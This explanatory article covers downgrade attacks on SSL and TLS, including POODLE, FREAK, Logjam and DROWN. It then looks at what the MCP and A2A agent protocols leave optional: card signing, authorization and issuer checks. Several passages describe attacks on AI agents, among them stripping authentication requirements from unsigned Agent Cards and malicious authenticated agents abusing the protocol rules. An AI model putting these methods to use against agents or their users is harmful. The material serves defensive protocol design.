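# Downgrade Attacks and Optional Safety Features in Agent Protocols

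## What a downgrade attack is and where agent protocols negotiate

A downgrade attack makes two programs use a version, algorithm or mode of a protocol that is weaker than the strongest one they both support. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange over a network. Widely used protocols exist in several versions and allow a choice of methods, mainly so that new software can still work with old. Two programs that connect must therefore agree on which version and methods to use, a process called negotiation. An attacker who cannot break the strongest protection the programs share can sometimes interfere with the negotiation so that they settle on one the attacker can break.

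The best-documented downgrade attacks concern Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, and its predecessor, the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). Since late 2024, software companies have been building newer protocols that connect AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, often through other programs. Agents can spend money, delete data and pass work to other agents, so protocol designers must decide how to handle limits on these actions, such as a rule that a person must approve a purchase. They can require every product to enforce a limit, or make it an option that two products may agree to do without. SSL and TLS offer some thirty years of experience with optional protections.

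### The handshake and the attacker in the middle

A client, such as a web browser, opens a connection, and a server answers it. Before exchanging anything private, they negotiate and authenticate in a series of opening messages called a handshake. In TLS 1.2, the client's first message gives the highest version it supports and a list of cryptographic methods in order of preference. The server replies with its selection from that list and a certificate as evidence of its identity, and the two then work out the secret keys for the rest of the connection. The first messages must be sent before those keys exist, which leaves them exposed.

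*What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) assumes an attacker on the path between client and server, such as someone who controls a router or wireless access point. This attacker can read, change, drop or insert messages, and has enough computing power to break weak cryptography but not strong cryptography.

Suppose a client and a server both support a strong mode and a weak mode, and both prefer the strong one. The client offers "strong, weak", but an attacker deletes "strong" before the offer reaches the server. The altered offer looks the same as one from an old client that supports only the weak mode, so the server accepts the weak mode. The client sees that the server's choice is on its own list and goes ahead. Both programs have followed their rules, so neither reports an error.

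Let C be the set of modes the client offers and S the set the server will accept. Without interference, they negotiate the strongest mode in C ∩ S, the modes on both lists. In a downgrade attack, the attacker replaces C with a smaller set C′, and the server picks the strongest mode in C′ ∩ S. The attack succeeds if that mode is weaker than the one they would have negotiated without interference and both ends continue anyway. Both parties must support the stronger mode that they fail to use, but Alashwali and Rasmussen point out that some downgrades work even when only one party supports the weak choice.

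SSL 2.0, from the 1990s, had essentially the weakness in the example. SSL 3.0 added a check at the end of the handshake, in which the client and server each verify that the other has seen the same messages. In the example, the client's record would contain two modes and the server's only one, so the connection would stop. But the check relies on keys produced by the same handshake, so if the weak mode lets an attacker recover those keys before the handshake ends, the attacker can also forge the check.

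### Three ways a protection goes missing

A connection can also end up without a protection when nobody has tampered with anything. It helps to keep three cases apart:

- **Stripped.** Both parties offer the protection and an attacker removes the offer on the way.
- **Declined.** One party offers it and the other does not accept, because its software lacks the feature or because its operator prefers to do without. The strong mode was never in C ∩ S, and the negotiation has worked as designed.
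- **Left off.** The software on both sides may contain the feature, but nobody switched it on, so neither party offers it.

Only stripping is a downgrade attack in the strict sense.

The Agent Card in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) can illustrate all three. It is a file that an AI agent publishes to state its identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. The publisher can sign the card cryptographically, and a client can verify the signature. In *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a software framework for building agents, signing and verifying are opt-in and independent of each other. A publisher may decline to sign for a client that is ready to verify, or both may leave signing off. According to the documentation, someone who tampers with an unsigned card in transit can also remove an authentication requirement from it, which would be stripping.

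The client often cannot tell these cases apart. If it offers "strong, weak" and receives "weak", the server may lack the strong mode, or an attacker may have removed "strong" from the offer. But the cases need different remedies. Comparing the client's and server's records of the handshake exposes stripping, but it doesn't help when the server declines the strong mode, because the records then match. In that case, the client can only refuse to connect or accept the risk. When a feature has been left off, the obvious remedy is to change the default setting.

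Declining matters especially for agents, because the other party may be the adversary. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, assumes that the attacker is a fully authenticated participant rather than someone on the network path. This attacker follows every rule of the protocol, whether as a client, a server or an intermediary that plays both roles, and exploits what the rules fail to cover. Protecting messages in transit does not defend against such an attacker.

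### Four questions about any downgrade

Alashwali and Rasmussen compared fifteen published downgrade attacks, from SSL 2.0 to a draft of TLS 1.3, and built a taxonomy around four questions.

| Question | Possible answers | The example above |
|---|---|---|
| What is downgraded? | A cryptographic algorithm, the protocol version, or the whole layer of encryption | The algorithm, if the two modes stand for two ciphers |
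| Through which vulnerability? | A faulty program, a flaw in the protocol's design, or a flaw in the arrangements of trust around it | Design: nothing protects the list of modes |
| By what method? | Changing, dropping or inserting messages | Changing a message |
| With what damage? | Security broken, or only weakened | Depends on how weak the weak mode is |

An attacker can cause a downgrade by dropping messages, without changing any of them. When a handshake fails, some clients fall back to an older version and try again, assuming the server is too old for the new one. An attacker who discards the first attempt can trigger this retry at will.

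Thirteen of the fifteen attacks broke security, meaning that secrecy, authentication or integrity was lost. The other two led the parties to a less preferred mode that nobody had yet broken. The figure of thirteen calls for some caution because nine of the fifteen attacks had no working implementation, and Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly classified those nine by the worst case.

Mail servers can upgrade a plain connection to TLS, but the mail protocol does not require it, and many servers that support TLS continue in plain text if the upgrade fails for any reason. Alashwali and Rasmussen classify this as a vulnerability of design, rather than a fault in the software or its configuration, because the specification never made TLS compulsory. By their reasoning, a protocol's design is partly at fault when an attacker removes a protection that the protocol left optional.

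The taxonomy is a limited guide to agent protocols. Alashwali and Rasmussen derived it from TLS and left its application to other protocols for future work. It also covers only attacks by an outsider on the network path, not a counterpart that simply declines an offered feature.

### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. With this shared standard, ten applications and twenty tools need thirty implementations of the protocol instead of two hundred separate connectors. The overview of the MCP specification distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from the clients, which are connectors inside it, and the servers, which supply the tools and data. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main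 development kits. The same release removed the handshake at the start of a connection, but clients and servers still negotiate. Under the current MCP rules on versions, each request names the version it uses, and the server accepts or rejects it. A rejection lists the versions the server supports, so the client can choose one and try again. The two sides also negotiate optional extensions, and a client built for both old and new servers can fall back to the earlier handshake.

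A2A lets independent agents find one another, communicate and delegate tasks, whereas MCP connects applications to tools and data (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and passed it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. Since August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, has hosted it. In the typical arrangement that Lotfi and colleagues describe, a company's own agent uses MCP to query internal databases, then uses A2A to delegate billing or a compliance review to agents that other organisations run. The remote agent does not expose its reasoning, memory or tools, which protects its owner's intellectual property but prevents the client from checking what happens to the task. Much of the negotiation in A2A relies on the Agent Card, where the remote agent lists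 its interfaces, optional capabilities, extensions and accepted forms of authentication. The client chooses among them and names a protocol version with each request. The A2A specification advises clients that need the latest features to avoid automatic fallback to older versions, because they could lose functions silently.

### Required, recommended and optional

Both specifications use requirement terms from internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines several of these terms, which are written in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after weighing the full implications. MAY marks something truly optional.

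Under the second half of the definition of MAY, a product without an option MUST be prepared to work with a product that has it, and vice versa, except for whatever the option provides. This is harmless for a convenience such as a progress bar, but when the option is a protection, a product that has it must be prepared to work with a partner that lacks it. Bradner also told authors to use the strong words sparingly, only where two products could not otherwise work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. His example of harm was excessive retransmission of data, but the wording is broad enough to cover an agent's unauthorised purchase.

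MUST can also apply to either implementing a feature or using it. A feature is mandatory to implement if every conforming product has to contain it, even if the user may leave it off. It is mandatory to use if a conforming connection cannot take place without it. MCP has a small example of a feature that is only mandatory to implement. According to the Model Context Protocol page on versioning, every server has to offer a call that lets clients discover its versions and capabilities, but clients never have to make that call. If a protection is mandatory to implement, conforming software cannot decline it for lack of support, but the protection may still be left off. If it is mandatory to use and both ends enforce that rule, it cannot be left off, and an attacker who tries to strip it can break the connection but not weaken it.

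When a protection is missing, a program fails closed if it refuses the connection or action, and fails open if it goes ahead anyway. The mail servers that continue in plain text fail open, so mail gets delivered but is not kept secret. A2A lets an agent fail closed by marking an extension as required in its card. The agent must then return an error to any client that does not declare support. In MCP, if only one side supports an extension, that side must either revert to the core protocol or reject the request, and the developer decides which. Where the extension is a protection, reverting amounts to failing open. Failing closed, however, shuts out older products and lets an attacker cause an outage by interfering with the negotiation, though an attacker on the network path could cause that outage anyway by dropping every message.

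### Security features and safety constraints

Security features such as encryption, authentication and signing protect the channel between two parties or establish who the parties are. Safety constraints limit what an agent may do, regardless of who it is talking to or how well the channel is protected. Examples include human approval before a payment, a spending cap and a duty to stop when told.

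The signature on an Agent Card is a security feature. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains that a valid signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must still decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The guide also describes something closer to a safety constraint. An A2A agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task and ask for it, and the pause itself does not authorise anything. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gave the everyday example of an MCP tool that checks with the user before it creates a project that costs money or runs a query that would delete data.

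The two kinds of protection differ in what the other party can observe. A server can tell from the messages it receives whether a connection is encrypted, and a client can verify a signature with the right key. But if the other party receives a message that a person has approved an action, it can confirm only that some program sent the message. In the MCP overview, the maintainers call for the user's explicit consent before a host invokes any tool, but they acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". All fifteen attacks in the 2018 taxonomy removed or weakened security features, so the history of TLS alone is not enough to determine how far their lessons apply to limits on an agent's conduct.

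## How SSL and TLS connections were downgraded

Netscape developed SSL in the 1990s, and by 1996 SSL 2.0 was the usual protection for web traffic. Shortly before SSL 3.0 came into wide use, *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1996) examined it and listed the faults of SSL 2.0. The paper outlined several of the weaknesses behind the attacks that other researchers published between 2014 and 2016.

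### The check that SSL 3.0 added

During the handshake, a client and server agree on a ciphersuite, which is a named set of methods for exchanging keys, encrypting data and detecting changes to it. SSL 2.0 did not authenticate the lists of ciphersuites they exchanged, so an active attacker could remove the strong ones unnoticed, leaving the connection only as strong as the weakest ciphersuite that both ends would accept. Wagner and Schneier called this "least common denominator" security.

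SSL 3.0 closed this gap with a check at the end of the handshake. Each side takes the handshake messages it has sent and received and computes a message authentication code (MAC) over them, which is a short tag that only someone with the right key can produce. It sends the tag in its last handshake message, called Finished, and the other side ends the connection if the tag does not match the messages it saw.

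The client and server key these tags with the master secret, a 48-byte value they establish during the handshake. They also derive the session keys that encrypt their data from the master secret, but finding a session key does not reveal it. An attacker who discovered a weak session key could read the data but could not forge the tags. This protection fails if the method of establishing the master secret is weak, as it was in FREAK and Logjam.

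Wagner and Schneier also found gaps in the new design. The MAC left out a short message that tells the other side to switch on the newly agreed protection. On a connection that used authentication without encryption, an attacker who suppressed this message could stop both sides from checking the data they received. Strong encryption prevented the attack. With a 40-bit key, the attacker would have had to find the key while the connection waited. In the 1997 revision of their paper, Wagner and Schneier considered this out of reach for many attackers, but warned that faster computers might change that. They also found that a test version of Netscape's reference code lacked the step that would have blocked the attack. A developer added it before the final release.

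In some handshakes, the server sends a temporary public key and signs it to prove where it came from. Another gap was that this signature covered the numbers that make up the key but not the name of the method they belonged to, so a client might use them in a different method, where they gave no protection. Wagner and Schneier's general rule was that a protocol should "authenticate what was meant, not what was said", meaning that the signature should cover everything the receiver needs to interpret the message. Netscape's reference code would have detected that the numbers had the wrong form, but the specification did not require that test. The gap remained in every version up to TLS 1.2.

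Servers would also continue to accept SSL 2.0, which had no check, so an attacker could try to pass off an SSL 3.0 client as an old one. Paul Kocher, one of SSL 3.0's designers, found a way to detect this. Clients that supported SSL 3.0 placed a fixed pattern in the otherwise random filler of an encrypted message, and a server that also supported SSL 3.0 would refuse to continue if it found the pattern on an SSL 2.0 connection. Wagner and Schneier thought this worked in normal circumstances but were less sure about resumed sessions. They added that the issue would be "irrelevant in the long term when servers stop accepting SSL 2.0 connections".

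### Export-grade cryptography

Before 2000, US regulations restricted the strength of cryptography in exported software. SSL and TLS 1.0 therefore included ciphersuites with short keys. Alashwali and Rasmussen give the limits as 40 bits for symmetric and 512 bits for asymmetric encryption.

In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same secret key, and an attacker can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, tested 515 million keys a second on a graphics processor that cost about $400. At that rate, one processor would try all 2^40 keys in about 36 minutes. Each additional bit doubles the work, so trying all 128-bit keys would take 2^88 times as long.

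Asymmetric encryption uses a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which its owner keeps secret. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. There are much faster ways to do this than trying every possibility, so asymmetric keys must be far longer than symmetric ones. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) estimated that going from 768 to 1,024 bits multiplies the work of the best known method by about 1,220. Adding 256 bits to a symmetric key would multiply the work by 2^256.

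The 512-bit limit was supposed to leave keys that only the US National Security Agency (NSA) could break, but in 1999 researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number for the first time (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017, *A Messy State of the Union*). The US government relaxed its export rules in 2000, TLS 1.1 later deprecated the export ciphersuites, and mainstream browsers eventually stopped offering them. But the code for them stayed in TLS libraries, the shared components that most programs use for TLS, and many servers kept the export ciphersuites enabled so that old clients could still connect.

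Keeping old modes on a server seemed harmless because, as Beurdouche and colleagues explain, a client that accepts only strong modes should be safe even if the server also supports weak ones. Removing old modes, however, might lose an operator some visitors. Aviram and colleagues found that many mail operators enabled as many versions and ciphersuites as possible because the alternative was often plain text, and the operators assumed that bad encryption was better than none.

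Researchers developed four attacks that showed this reasoning was wrong. The figures below count servers that were vulnerable, not servers known to have been attacked.

### POODLE: a retry with SSL 3.0

In October 2014, researchers at Google published the POODLE attack, short for Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption. SSL 3.0 was then eighteen years old. TLS had replaced it in normal use, but browsers and servers still supported it to work with older software.

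The weakness was in how SSL 3.0 handled padding, the filler that completes the last block of data when a cipher encrypts in fixed-size blocks. The protocol did not authenticate the padding, so a server could not reliably detect changes to it. Whether the server accepted or rejected an altered message revealed a little about the encrypted contents. An attacker needed 256 requests on average to learn one byte, and did not have to break a key or do a large computation. The likely target was a login cookie, a short piece of data that a browser sends with each request to show that its user has signed in.

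Clients and servers that both supported TLS would not normally have chosen SSL 3.0. But some servers failed when they received a version number they did not recognise, so browser makers had browsers retry failed connections with older versions. An attacker who blocked the first attempts could therefore force the browser down to SSL 3.0.

The Finished check could not detect this because it covers only one handshake, and the failed TLS attempts were separate handshakes. When the browser tried again with SSL 3.0, it and the server saw the same messages, so their tags matched. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe fallback as a technique used by client software. The attack would have succeeded even if negotiation inside TLS had worked perfectly, because the browser had started a second negotiation with a lower offer.

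Any server that still accepted SSL 3.0 was at risk when a browser with this kind of fallback connected to it. In December 2014, researchers announced a variant of the attack that affected TLS itself, because some products did not check padding as the TLS specifications required. About 10% of the servers in SSL Pulse, a survey of web servers, were vulnerable to the variant. Switching off SSL 3.0 did not protect these servers, because the attacker did not need a downgrade.

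### FREAK: old code in new clients

FREAK (Factoring RSA Export Keys) became public in March 2015. The attack relied on a weak option, export-grade RSA, and on a programming error in clients.

In an ordinary RSA handshake, the server sends a certificate containing its long-term public key. The client encrypts a secret value with this key, and both sides derive the master secret from that value. In an export-grade handshake, the server also sends a temporary 512-bit key, and the client encrypts the value with that key instead. By 2015, mainstream browsers neither offered nor accepted export-grade RSA. But Beurdouche and colleagues found that several TLS libraries would still accept a temporary key during an ordinary RSA handshake, where it did not belong, and use it in place of the certificate's key. A browser that requested full-strength RSA could therefore end up using a 512-bit key if the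 server still supported the export option.

Beurdouche and colleagues traced the error to how developers combined different kinds of handshake. The TLS standard lists the order of messages for each kind, but leaves developers to write the state machine, the part of a program that tracks which message may come next. Suppose one handshake requires message A followed by B, and another requires C followed by D. To reuse code, a developer may write a program that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. The program handles both handshakes correctly, but it also accepts A followed by D, a sequence that no specification describes and nobody has analysed for security.

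Researchers tested eight TLS libraries with a tool that sends messages in forbidden orders and records whether the other program rejects them. They found serious flaws in six. Java's server code wrongly accepted 46 of 94 forbidden sequences. OpenSSL, which many web servers and Android phones use, did much better, with 3 errors in 83 tests of its client code, but one such error made the FREAK attack possible. Apple's and Microsoft's libraries had the same vulnerability. Affected browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and versions of Chrome and Opera.

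The Finished check should have exposed the attack, because the client had recorded an ordinary handshake and the server had recorded an export-grade one. But an attacker who factored the 512-bit key could recover the master secret and forge matching tags. Factoring took hours, much longer than a handshake, but many servers used the same temporary key until they restarted, typically for days, because generating a new one for every connection took a lot of computation. An attacker who factored the key could keep using it until the server restarted.

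Internet-wide scans suggested that more than 25% of HTTPS servers still supported export-grade RSA, which Beurdouche and colleagues called "a surprisingly high number". Their collaborator Nadia Heninger factored keys from prominent websites within hours on rented Amazon computers, and some estimates put the cost as low as $100 a key. FREAK required both a flaw in the client and a server that still supported export-grade RSA, so updating the client was enough to stop it.

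### Logjam: a key broken before the check

Logjam, which Adrian and colleagues first published in May 2015, exploited a flaw in TLS itself and needed no such programming error. The attack used export-grade Diffie-Hellman, another method of establishing the master secret.

In Diffie-Hellman, the client and server use a public prime number p and a public number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p, written g^a mod p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23 and g = 5, for example, a client with a = 6 sends 8 and a server with b = 15 sends 19. The client computes 19^6 mod 23 and the server computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but must find a or b to get the result. Finding either one is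 the discrete logarithm problem, which is easy for small primes and very hard for sufficiently large ones.

The export rules limited p to 512 bits. An export-grade server sent its numbers in the same form as an ordinary server, and its signature did not cover the choice of ciphersuite. An attacker could therefore make the server select export-grade Diffie-Hellman while the client treated the connection as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The client would verify a genuine signature and continue with a 512-bit prime, although it had never offered an export ciphersuite. Wagner and Schneier had described this gap in the signature in 1996. Alashwali and Rasmussen also list an attack that exploited it to confuse two forms of Diffie-Hellman.

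As with FREAK, the client and server had different records of the handshake, and the Finished check should have ended the connection. But the master secret came from the weak exchange, so an attacker who could find b before the handshake finished could calculate the master secret and send the client a valid tag.

Breaking a 512-bit exchange from scratch took far too long for that. But most of the work in the best known method, the number field sieve, depends only on the prime p, so an attacker can do this part in advance and reuse the result against every server with the same prime. Adrian and colleagues did this for two primes. Each took about a week and used thousands of processor cores at the busiest stage. They could then break an individual exchange in about 70 seconds on average, and sometimes in as little as 34. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the preparation to about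 two days.

The computation needed to attack a weak prime was worthwhile because many servers shared the same one. Of the popular websites that supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 82% used the same prime, which was built into many versions of the Apache web server. Another 10% used the default prime of an Apache add-on, and the remaining 8% used 463 different primes. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that reusing a prime is not a problem if it is large enough, but when the prime is weak, one computation can threaten a huge number of servers.

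Most browsers would ordinarily give up on a handshake that took seventy seconds, but some other programs waited much longer. Some servers also reused the same b for many connections, in certain Microsoft products for two hours. To save time, some browsers used a feature called False Start, which sent their first data before they had received the server's Finished message. They were relying on the negotiated ciphersuite before anyone had confirmed it, so an attacker could record that data and decrypt it later, even if the check then failed.

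In a March 2015 scan, Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of the 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable because they supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman. They put the share at 3.4% among all HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust. These shares are lower than the 25% for FREAK, but this attack worked even against up-to-date browsers that had no bug like the one FREAK relied on. Browser makers responded by changing their browsers to reject short primes.

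Adrian and colleagues also looked at 1,024-bit primes, which were then in ordinary use and widely considered secure. They estimated that special hardware costing about $13 million, which a national intelligence agency could afford, could do the preparatory work for one such prime in a year. After doing this work for the most common primes, an attacker could passively decrypt traffic to about 18% of popular HTTPS sites and 66% of the virtual private networks they examined. They argued that leaked documents were consistent with the NSA having done this, but acknowledged that the agency might have used other means. The cryptographers Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir disputed the practical implications. If the estimate is right, the normal option of the 1990s was also becoming breakable, though more slowly than the export-grade one.

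### DROWN: harm to clients that never used the old version

By 2016, SSL 2.0 had been obsolete for two decades and most modern clients could not use it, but some servers still supported it. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reported that security professionals had not considered this a threat, because no modern client would choose SSL 2.0 in a negotiation.

DROWN, short for Decrypting RSA using Obsolete and Weakened eNcryption, made SSL 2.0 a threat to TLS connections because operators commonly used the same RSA key for both. In SSL 2.0, a server that received an encrypted secret replied before the client had shown that it knew the secret. The reply revealed information about how the message had decrypted, and an attacker could extract it by trying every possible value of the 40 bits that export-grade mode kept secret. After enough replies, the attacker could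 decrypt a secret from a recorded TLS connection. The attack extended a technique that the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. TLS servers had defences against the original technique, but in SSL 2.0 the same defences helped the attacker.

The victim's client never made an SSL 2.0 connection, so refusing SSL 2.0 would not have protected it. It could have been using TLS 1.2, the latest version at the time, with a 2,048-bit RSA key. In the general form of the attack, nobody interfered with the TLS handshake, so the Finished check detected nothing wrong.

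The client and server used the strongest version they both supported, so strictly speaking this is not a downgrade. Alashwali and Rasmussen include only a faster variant, called special DROWN, in their taxonomy. This variant exploited errors in OpenSSL and was quick enough for an attacker to interfere with a live connection, for example by making the two sides use RSA key exchange when they would have preferred another method. Both forms belong in this history because an old option that a server kept for compatibility made them possible.

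In the general DROWN attack, an attacker had to record about 1,000 TLS connections to decrypt one of them. Decrypting one may be enough if it contains a password. Aviram and colleagues did the necessary computation, about 2^50 trial encryptions, in under eight hours on rented Amazon machines for $440. Special DROWN took less than a minute on a single processor core.

In early 2016, researchers scanned the internet for servers that supported SSL 2.0, and then for other servers that shared a key with one of them. For example, an attacker could use a mail server that supported SSL 2.0 to decrypt traffic to a website if both had the same RSA key.

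| Service | Supported SSL 2.0 | Vulnerable to general DROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted websites (HTTPS) | 17% | 33% |
| Mail transfer (SMTP) | 28% | 50% |
| Mail retrieval (POP3) | 10% | 42% |
| Mail retrieval (IMAP) | 11% | 42% |
| Mail submission over TLS (SMTPS) | 8% | 40% |

Sharing keys roughly doubled the number of web servers at risk, to about 11.5 million. An operator could have removed SSL 2.0 from a website and still left it vulnerable by keeping the protocol enabled on a mail server that used the same key. Among HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust, 10% supported SSL 2.0 and 22% were vulnerable. Special DROWN affected 26% of all HTTPS servers.

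The danger also extended to QUIC, a protocol much newer than TLS 1.2. Google designed QUIC to set up secure connections faster, and it relied on a configuration message that the server signed with its long-term key. Aviram and colleagues calculated that an attacker could use an SSL 2.0 server to forge this signature for about $9.5 million, or much more cheaply if that server had the OpenSSL errors. The attacker could then impersonate the target server indefinitely, even if the target did not support QUIC. Google said it would change the protocol.

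### Compatibility, untested code and delay

Each of these attacks relied on a weak option that had been kept so that old software would continue to work. Most of the people it put at risk did not need it. POODLE affected users whose browsers and servers both supported TLS. FREAK and Logjam affected clients that had stopped offering export-grade cryptography, and DROWN affected clients that could not use SSL 2.0. An operator who weighed old clients' need for the option only against the risk to those clients would have underestimated the harm, because the option also put everyone else at risk.

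Old options also leave code in a program that ordinary use rarely tests. Two correctly written programs never send the message that triggered FREAK, so the error stays hidden in normal connections. OpenSSL's handshake code had grown over 17 years as developers added versions and features, and Beurdouche and colleagues found it difficult to tell which sequences of messages it would accept. OpenSSL's developers later rewrote that code from scratch. DROWN uncovered a similar problem. An OpenSSL server would accept an SSL 2.0 ciphersuite that its operator had disabled if the client asked for it. Normal clients choose only from the list the server sends, so the setting appeared to work, and some operators wrongly believed they had removed the weak option.

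Better testing would not have prevented every downgrade attack. Logjam exploited a flaw in the specification, so a program could follow the specification exactly and still be vulnerable. The gap in the signature had been public since 1996. It later became easier to exploit, and researchers discovered that many servers used the same two primes.

Logjam came nineteen years after Wagner and Schneier described that gap, and FREAK came sixteen years after a 512-bit RSA number was first factored. DROWN came eighteen years after Bleichenbacher's technique and twenty years after Wagner and Schneier had looked forward to the end of SSL 2.0. About 6 million HTTPS servers still supported SSL 2.0 when DROWN appeared.

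Aviram and colleagues think software companies are right to value compatibility, but point out that companies usually give it up only when someone demonstrates a practical attack. They argue that waiting this long works badly for cryptography, where the first sign of weakness can appear long before anyone can exploit it. Once an attack was practical, companies could move quickly. Chrome stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 within weeks of POODLE and disabled the version by default within about three months, and OpenSSL responded to DROWN by making it impossible to configure a vulnerable server. Twenty years after his paper with Wagner, Schneier saw the same pressure to stay compatible. "Everyone wants backwards compatibility, so we're caught in that again and again," he told Dark Reading for its article *SSL Drowns in Yet Another Serious Security Flaw*.

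## What MCP and A2A require and what they leave optional

MCP and A2A are at most about two years old, so they have little obsolete cryptography to support, but both leave important protections optional. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a server does not have to check who is using it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", and the many MUSTs that follow apply only to products that support authorization. A2A version 1.0 requires encryption in production and tells servers to authenticate every request. However, each agent decides what authentication to ask for, and its publisher may leave the Agent Card unsigned.

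Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. The two overlap in practice, because a server usually has to identify the requester before applying the right permissions.

### OAuth, access tokens and audiences

Suppose an assistant needs to read a calendar that another company hosts. The user could hand over their password, but the assistant could then do anything the user can do until the user changed the password. The OAuth standard avoids this. The user signs in at a separate service, called the authorization server, and approves the assistant's request. The server then gives the assistant an access token, a string of characters that the assistant sends with each request. The assistant never holds the user's password, as the login-software company WorkOS points out in *What is MCP authorization?* (2026).

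A token can be much more limited than a password. It usually expires, and its scopes define the kinds of action it permits, such as reading files but not changing them. It can also have an intended audience, which is the server it is for. The audience matters because anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it. If a calendar server accepts tokens meant for a mail server, someone who steals a mail token can read the calendar too.

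In MCP, the client inside the AI application obtains the token and the MCP server receives it. Under the July 2026 rules, connecting to a server that requires authorization takes six steps:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the HTTP error code 401 and points the client to a document that names the authorization server.
2. The client looks up the authorization server's published details and records its identifier, called the issuer.
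3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server, where the user signs in and approves the request.
4. The browser returns to the client with an authorization code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token, and includes the token in every later request.

An attacker who intercepts the code at step 4 could try to exchange it before the client does. Clients prevent this with PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a secret before step 3 and sends the authorization server a value calculated from it. At step 5 the client has to send the secret itself, which an attacker who stole only the code does not have.

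### How MCP authorization developed

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, defined a way to connect over HTTP but had no authorization rules. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), its designers built it for one AI application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a server on the same computer.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. A server that required authorization had to return a 401 error to an unauthorized client, which would then start the OAuth process. The MCP server could handle authorization itself or use a separate authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, an early draft of the rules written for MCP's original HTTP connection method, had already made authorization OPTIONAL.

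MCP's June 2025 revision made resource indicators mandatory, according to *MCP’s Auth Hardening* by the security company Tigera. A resource indicator is a field in which the client tells the authorization server which MCP server it wants a token for. Under the current rules, the client MUST send it even if the authorization server does not support the feature. An MCP server MUST check that each token was meant for it, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other token.

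When an MCP server calls another service, it must obtain a separate token for that service rather than forward the client's. Otherwise, the other service might trust the request as the MCP server's own, or assume that the MCP server had already checked the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* calls this the confused deputy problem, because a trusted intermediary uses its position for someone who has no right to it. According to the same page, resource indicators tie a token to its audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability", so a client can follow the rule and still not get this protection. The June 2025 revision strengthened the rules for tokens but again made authorization OPTIONAL (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

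The November 2025 revision of MCP changed how clients register with authorization servers. An authorization server needs basic details about a client, such as its name and the addresses the browser may return to after the user signs in. Developers who know each other can arrange this in advance, but an MCP client often connects to servers its developer has never heard of. Earlier versions of MCP used dynamic client registration, in which the client submits its details automatically and receives an identifier. The revision kept this method as optional (MAY) for compatibility and recommended (SHOULD) a newer one, Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the identifier is a web address. The client's developer publishes the details at that address, and the authorization server fetches them.

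Neither a web address nor a name proves which program is requesting access. A malicious program on the user's own computer can still pose as a genuine client, and the approval page will show the genuine client's name. MCP relies on the user to notice the impersonation. The authorization server MUST clearly display where the browser will return, and SHOULD add a warning if that is only an address on the user's own computer.

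### The issuer check of July 2026

An MCP client may deal with many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of these servers tries to get the client to send it a code or token that an honest server issued. PKCE alone does not prevent this, because the client sends its PKCE secret to the attacker along with the code.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) considers two known defences. One is to use a different return address for each authorization server, so the client can tell from the address which one replied. This does not work with Client ID Metadata Documents, the registration method that MCP had recommended since November 2025, because each document is a fixed list and cannot include an address for every authorization server the client might meet. The other defence, which the July 2026 release adopted, is for the authorization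 server to include its issuer identifier when it returns the code. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded at step 2 and stops if they differ.

Clients MUST compare the issuer whenever a response contains one, but authorization servers only SHOULD include it. Lauber chose the weaker word because some authorization servers do not send an issuer. Those that do MUST also announce it in their published details, and the announcement determines what happens when the issuer is missing:

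| Authorization server announces that it sends the issuer | Issuer in the response | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with its record |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with its record |
| No | No | Proceeds |

The announcement lets a client tell whether a missing issuer should have been there or the authorization server never sends one. This works only if the client got the published details from a source it has validated. In the last row, the client fails open. According to the security page, the check gives no protection when an honest authorization server does not send its issuer.

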